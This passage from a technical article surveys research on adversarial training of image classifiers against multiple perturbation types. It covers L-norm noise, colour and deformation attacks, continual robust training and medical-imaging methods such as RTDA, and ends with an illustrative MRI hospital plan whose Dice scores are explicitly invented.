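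The table gives accuracy in per cent. The specialists are separate networks, each tested on the attack it trained on.

| Dataset and training | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, specialists | 71.0 | 66.2 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, average | 64.1 | 60.8 | – | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10, max | 65.7 | 62.5 | – | 61.1 |
| MNIST, specialists | 91.1 | 78.5 | 71.8 | – |
| MNIST, average | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
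| MNIST, max | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Joint training lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points per attack on CIFAR-10 and 14 to 25 on MNIST. Part of the MNIST loss comes from the search for adversarial examples, because the jointly trained networks again learned to ignore small pixel values, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient. Under L2 attacks, the max network scored 75.7% against PGD but 59.7% against the gradient-free Boundary Attack. Adding a perturbation type to training therefore helps only if the search can find harmful examples of that type.

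Both CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the losses in accuracy appeared only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. That would be a bigger problem in medical imaging, where labelled scans are scarce.

They also tested an attacker who mixes types, for instance using half the permitted noise with half the permitted rotation. On CIFAR-10, the max network trained on L∞ noise and on shifts and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one type, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Real scans can also have two faults at once, so a network trained on single faults needs testing on combinations.

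### The cost, and a cheaper alternative

Both strategies compute every attack for every image, so training takes longer with each added type. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured the training time on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: L2 noise, L∞ noise, a smooth deformation and a recolouring of the image. The max strategy took 61 hours and the average strategy took 52. Picking one attack at random for each batch took 13 hours.

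All three networks had an average accuracy between 54% and 55% over the four attacks. Their union accuracy differed more, at 37.4% for max, 30.4% for average and 30.8% for random choice. The extra computation for max therefore helped mainly against an attacker who can choose among the perturbation types.

The gap in training time widens as the list of attacks grows. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks, including simulated snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression. The average strategy took about 13 hours and random choice about 40 minutes, but both reached a robust accuracy of about 51.4% on CIFAR-10.

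Their own method treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks from a set of options and uses the results to guide later picks. It records how fast the loss under each attack is falling and whether training on one attack raises the loss under others. It then favours the attacks that have helped most, while still trying those it has used less. The gain over random choice was negligible on CIFAR-10, where the method scored 51.8%, and clearer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where it scored 57.8% against 55.9%. All 21 attacks were used in training, so these scores don't measure how well the method protects against a new one.

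In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an L∞-trained network on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most other kinds, but training on most of those other kinds weakened the network against norm-bounded attacks. This may be partly because the network was already L∞-trained and so had more norm-bounded protection to lose.

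Trade-offs can arise even between different strengths of one attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) found that networks trained at one L∞ limit usually did worse at another limit than networks trained at that other limit. They proposed a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an input.

### Why smooth changes and pixel noise compete

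*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the conflict between training against pixel noise and training against colour changes. To separate two classes, a network must respond to some direction of change in the image. If it must also ignore colour changes, it can use only the part of that direction unrelated to colour.

Suppose the useful direction has length 1 and a component of 0.6 along a colour change. If the network ignores the colour change, it can use only the remaining component, which has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. To separate the classes equally well, it must respond 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strongly to this component. Small L2 noise then raises the loss by up to 25% more. In MRI, a bias field could play the same role as the colour change. This argument applies only to small changes and assumes that the useful direction partly overlaps with the colour change.

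In CIFAR-100 experiments, a network trained with the average strategy scored 7.3% under an L∞ attack and 30.3% under a colour attack called ACE. RAMP, a method designed to balance several norms, scored 25.5% under the L∞ attack and 2.9% under ACE, although its training had also included ACE.

Xie and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. During training, their method groups the attacks into families according to the frequencies in the attacked images. A small classifier learns to predict which family produced an image and sends the image to a matching set of filters. This network scored 13.6% under the L∞ attack and 37.4% under ACE. Its average over seven attacks was 31.9%, compared with 25.6% for the average strategy.

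That is a better balance, but the L∞ score is still little more than half of RAMP's. The tests used only attacks used in training. Xie and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that misled the small classifier as well, but it was no more effective than the ordinary attack. A gradient-free attack would be a more convincing check, because the hard switch between filters obstructs the gradient.

### One search over several norms

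The max strategy runs a complete search for each norm and compares the results at the end. MSD (Maini et al., 2020) instead tries one step suited to each norm, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and repeats the process from there. This can find a damaging change that separate searches would miss.

Another shortcut is to train on L1 and L∞ attacks and rely on them to cover L2. The linear classifier with weights w shows why this can work. The largest drops in its score are:

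- L∞ limit ε∞: ε∞ Σ|w|
- L1 limit ε₁: ε₁ max|w|
- L2 limit ε₂: ε₂ √(Σw²)

Since Σw² can't exceed max|w| × Σ|w|, the L2 drop is at most ε₂/√(ε₁ε∞) times the larger of the L1 and L∞ drops. With Wang and colleagues' limits (ε∞ = 8/255, ε₁ = 12 and ε₂ = 0.5), that factor is about 0.81. A linear classifier that withstands the L1 and L∞ attacks therefore also withstands the L2 attack, even without training on it.

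For a deep network, this is only a reason to expect some transfer. It also doesn't cover disturbances outside these norm limits, such as a strong bias field, which can exceed all three at once.

### Perceptual distance and learned sets

A perceptual perturbation set contains every image that looks similar enough to the original, whatever kind of change produced it. To measure similarity, the program passes both images through a trained network φ and compares the internal features:

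$$S(x) = \{x' : \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

The search may combine noise, colour changes and small deformations as long as the features stay close to those of the original image. This broad set is meant to cover attacks that nobody listed in advance. Dai and colleagues consider such defences insufficient on their own, because they didn't reach high robustness across attacks in earlier benchmarks.

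If φ learned from ordinary photographs, it may treat the removal of a small lesion from a medical image as a minor change, even though the removal would make the original label wrong.

A learned perturbation set starts from examples instead of a formula. Engineers collect pairs of images that show the same scene under different conditions, such as one patient scanned on two machines, and train a generator g to turn one image into the other. A short code z controls the change:

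$$S(x) = \{g(x,z) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

The adversarial search then looks for the most damaging z. This could reproduce scanner differences that are hard to write down, but the generator can't be expected to produce faults that are absent from its examples.

PUAT, a related method, trains on adversarial images from a generative network instead of altering each image within a fixed norm. Xie and colleagues tested it on attacks it hadn't been trained on. On CIFAR-10, it scored 25.5% under an L∞ attack and 54.3% under an L2 attack, but only 1 to 17% under five colour attacks and 3.6% under a smooth deformation. A model trained with the average strategy, which included the colour attacks, scored 50 to 75% on them. A generator can evidently produce varied images that still omit a common kind of change.

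### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also pass doubtful images to a person. One way to train for this is to change the target along with the attack. For a clean image, the network should put all its confidence in the correct class. As the perturbation grows towards the limit, the target moves towards equal confidence in every class:

$$t = w\,y + (1-w)\,u$$

where y is the correct label, u gives every class the same probability, and w falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows. The system rejects any image whose highest confidence is below a threshold. If the network learns to become less certain as it moves away from ordinary images, it may also reject attacks larger than those in training, or of another type.

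A test on such attacks has to search for confident mistakes, since an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis gains nothing from an answer the system rejects, and it also has to count the rejections. Suppose that 100 attacked scans lead to 20 correct answers, 70 rejections and 10 confident errors. The error rate is 10% of all scans but 33% of the scans the system accepted. The hospital avoids most of the wrong diagnoses, but its radiologists have 70 extra scans to read, and the attacker may have wanted to cause that extra work.

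### Updating a deployed network

Dai and colleagues assume that no initial list will be complete. They train a network on one known attack and fine-tune it for ten passes through the data whenever a new attack appears. To preserve the earlier protection, they add a penalty for large changes in the network's raw outputs h:

$$L(h(x'),y) + \lambda \max_{x''\in S(x)} \|h(x'')-h(x)\|_2$$

They also prove that the gap between the losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these outputs. But the bound includes the movement caused by the new attack, which nobody can measure before that attack is known. The bound therefore supports the penalty but does not guarantee that protection will transfer.

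The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. In the last row, each update after the initial training used all the attacks known at that point.

| Training | L2 | Deformation | L∞ | Recolouring | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| L2, with penalty | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| L2, then deformation | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
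| L2, then deformation, both with penalty | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 21.1 |
| All four in turn, with penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

The network in the second row trained only on L2 noise, so its results show considerable transfer. The gain under deformation is less certain than under L∞, because Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack for L∞ but only a 20-step search for deformation and recolouring. A penalty that flattens the network's outputs could make such a search less effective.

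Even with the penalty, the update for deformation also lowered accuracy under the still unknown L∞ attack from 34.0% to 21.4%, and union accuracy from 31.3% to 21.1%. A hospital that tested only the known attacks would have missed these drops and considered the update successful.

The complete sequence took 27 hours, less than half as long as the max strategy. Its average accuracy was higher (58.9% against 54.2%), but its union accuracy was lower (34.9% against 37.4%). On two other datasets, training from scratch on all the attacks did better.

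In a broader test with 12 attacks, the penalty raised the average accuracy of an L2-trained network from 44.3% to 48.9%, but raised its union accuracy only from 0.1% to 5.9%. A penalty based on random noise did about as well on both measures, though it lowered accuracy under the L2 attack from 70.0% to 66.7%. During later updates, random noise often reduced union accuracy, so searching for perturbations rather than drawing them at random seems to matter more for keeping old protection than for preparing for unknown attacks.

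### Joining attacks and augmentation in medical images

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, from June 2025, describes a method called RTDA that combines worst-case pixel noise with ordinary contrast changes. For each image x, the program uses PGD to make an attacked copy x + δ*, and random augmentation to make another copy g(x). It then minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x+\delta^*),y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{JSD}}\big(f(x),\,f(g(x)),\,f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

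The first term rewards the correct diagnosis on the attacked copy. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averages the three predictions and penalises each one's difference from that average. The team compared RTDA with six baselines:

| Method | Images used for the diagnosis term | Additional consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | None |
| Adversarial training | PGD | None |
| AdvL | Clean and PGD | None |
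| DataAug | Clean and contrast-shifted | None |
| AugMix | Clean | Clean and two augmented copies |
| RobustAugMix | Clean | Clean, augmented and PGD |
| RTDA | PGD | Clean, augmented and PGD |

The three tasks were recognising COVID-19 and pneumonia in 6,432 chest X-rays, the same diseases in 3,119 ultrasound frames, and breast cancer in 9,173 mammograms. The team measured accuracy under PGD attacks of increasing size. For contrast shifts, it used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers (lower is better).

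On X-rays, adversarial training beat RTDA by 3 to 5 points under strong attacks. But RTDA was the only method that combined high robustness with a low Brier score on both clean and high-contrast images.

On mammograms, RTDA had the highest accuracy up to ε = 8, and only DataAug had a better Brier score at high contrast. Plain adversarial training beat the standard network by no more than 5 points at most attack sizes. The team suspects that the high resolution made attacks harder. The small training budget, ε = 0.15, may also explain the small gain. If this is an L2 limit on pixel values from 0 to 1, it amounts to about 0.04 grey levels per pixel when spread over the 1024 × 1024 image, so training on such images would differ little from training on clean ones.

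On ultrasound, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, while RobustAugMix fell to about 30%. Adversarial training was at least as robust as RTDA throughout, and AugMix and RobustAugMix did better on the contrast shifts. RTDA also lost some clean accuracy. The frames came from only 195 videos, and the paper doesn't report whether the team kept all frames from each video in the same set. If frames from one video were in both the training and test sets, their near-identical content would raise every score.

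The team tested RTDA only against PGD, the attack it had trained on, using 20 steps instead of the 7 in training, and left other attacks to future work. The contrast shifts were also part of its training. The baselines provide better evidence on transfer, and they show that neither PGD training nor contrast training replaced the other. On X-rays, the networks trained only on clean and PGD images were especially sensitive to high contrast, while DataAug and AugMix, which had trained on contrast changes but not on PGD, were less robust to attacks than RTDA.

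### A choice for one hospital

Consider a hospital that uses a network to outline the heart in MRI scans. It expects bias fields and patient motion, and it can't rule out that somebody will alter the pixels of a stored scan. A reasonable plan would be:

1. Train on smooth worst-case bias fields of up to 30%, as in the heart experiments.
2. Simulate motion in the raw k-space data, where it arises, and train on the worst of a short list of movements.
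3. Add PGD noise under a small L∞ limit, such as 2/255, after a radiologist has confirmed that the structures remain visible.
4. Keep half of each batch clean. Pick one disturbance at random for the other half, and sometimes combine two.
5. Hold out ghosting, k-space spikes, an L2 pixel attack and scans from another hospital.

The random choice in step 4 keeps the amount of computation close to that of training on a single perturbation type. The hospital should compute new attacks against the finished network, at several strengths, and include a gradient-free attack under the L∞ limit.

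For comparison, it needs an undefended network and one specialist for each trained disturbance. The following Dice scores are invented to show how to read the result:

| Test | Undefended | Specialist | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bias field | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Motion | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| PGD pixel noise | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| L2 pixel attack, held out | 0.06 | – | 0.41 |
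| Ghosting, held out | 0.70 | – | 0.71 |
| k-space spikes, held out | 0.49 | – | 0.38 |

The joint network performs nearly as well as the specialist networks, so one network can handle all three disturbances. If it had performed much worse, the cause would have been conflict between the types, and a larger network or fewer types might have helped.

The spike results show that the training set was too narrow. The network improved on everything it had trained on but became worse than the undefended network on spikes, which the scanner can produce. Spikes are a sensible artefact to hold out because, in the real heart experiments, bias-field training made them more harmful and pixel-noise training made them less harmful. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger when a network trains on both.

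The hospital should then add spikes to the training and hold out a different artefact, because spikes can't be used to test for transfer once the model has trained on them. It should also check each held-out score separately, because the average rises from 0.42 to 0.50 despite the damage from spikes.
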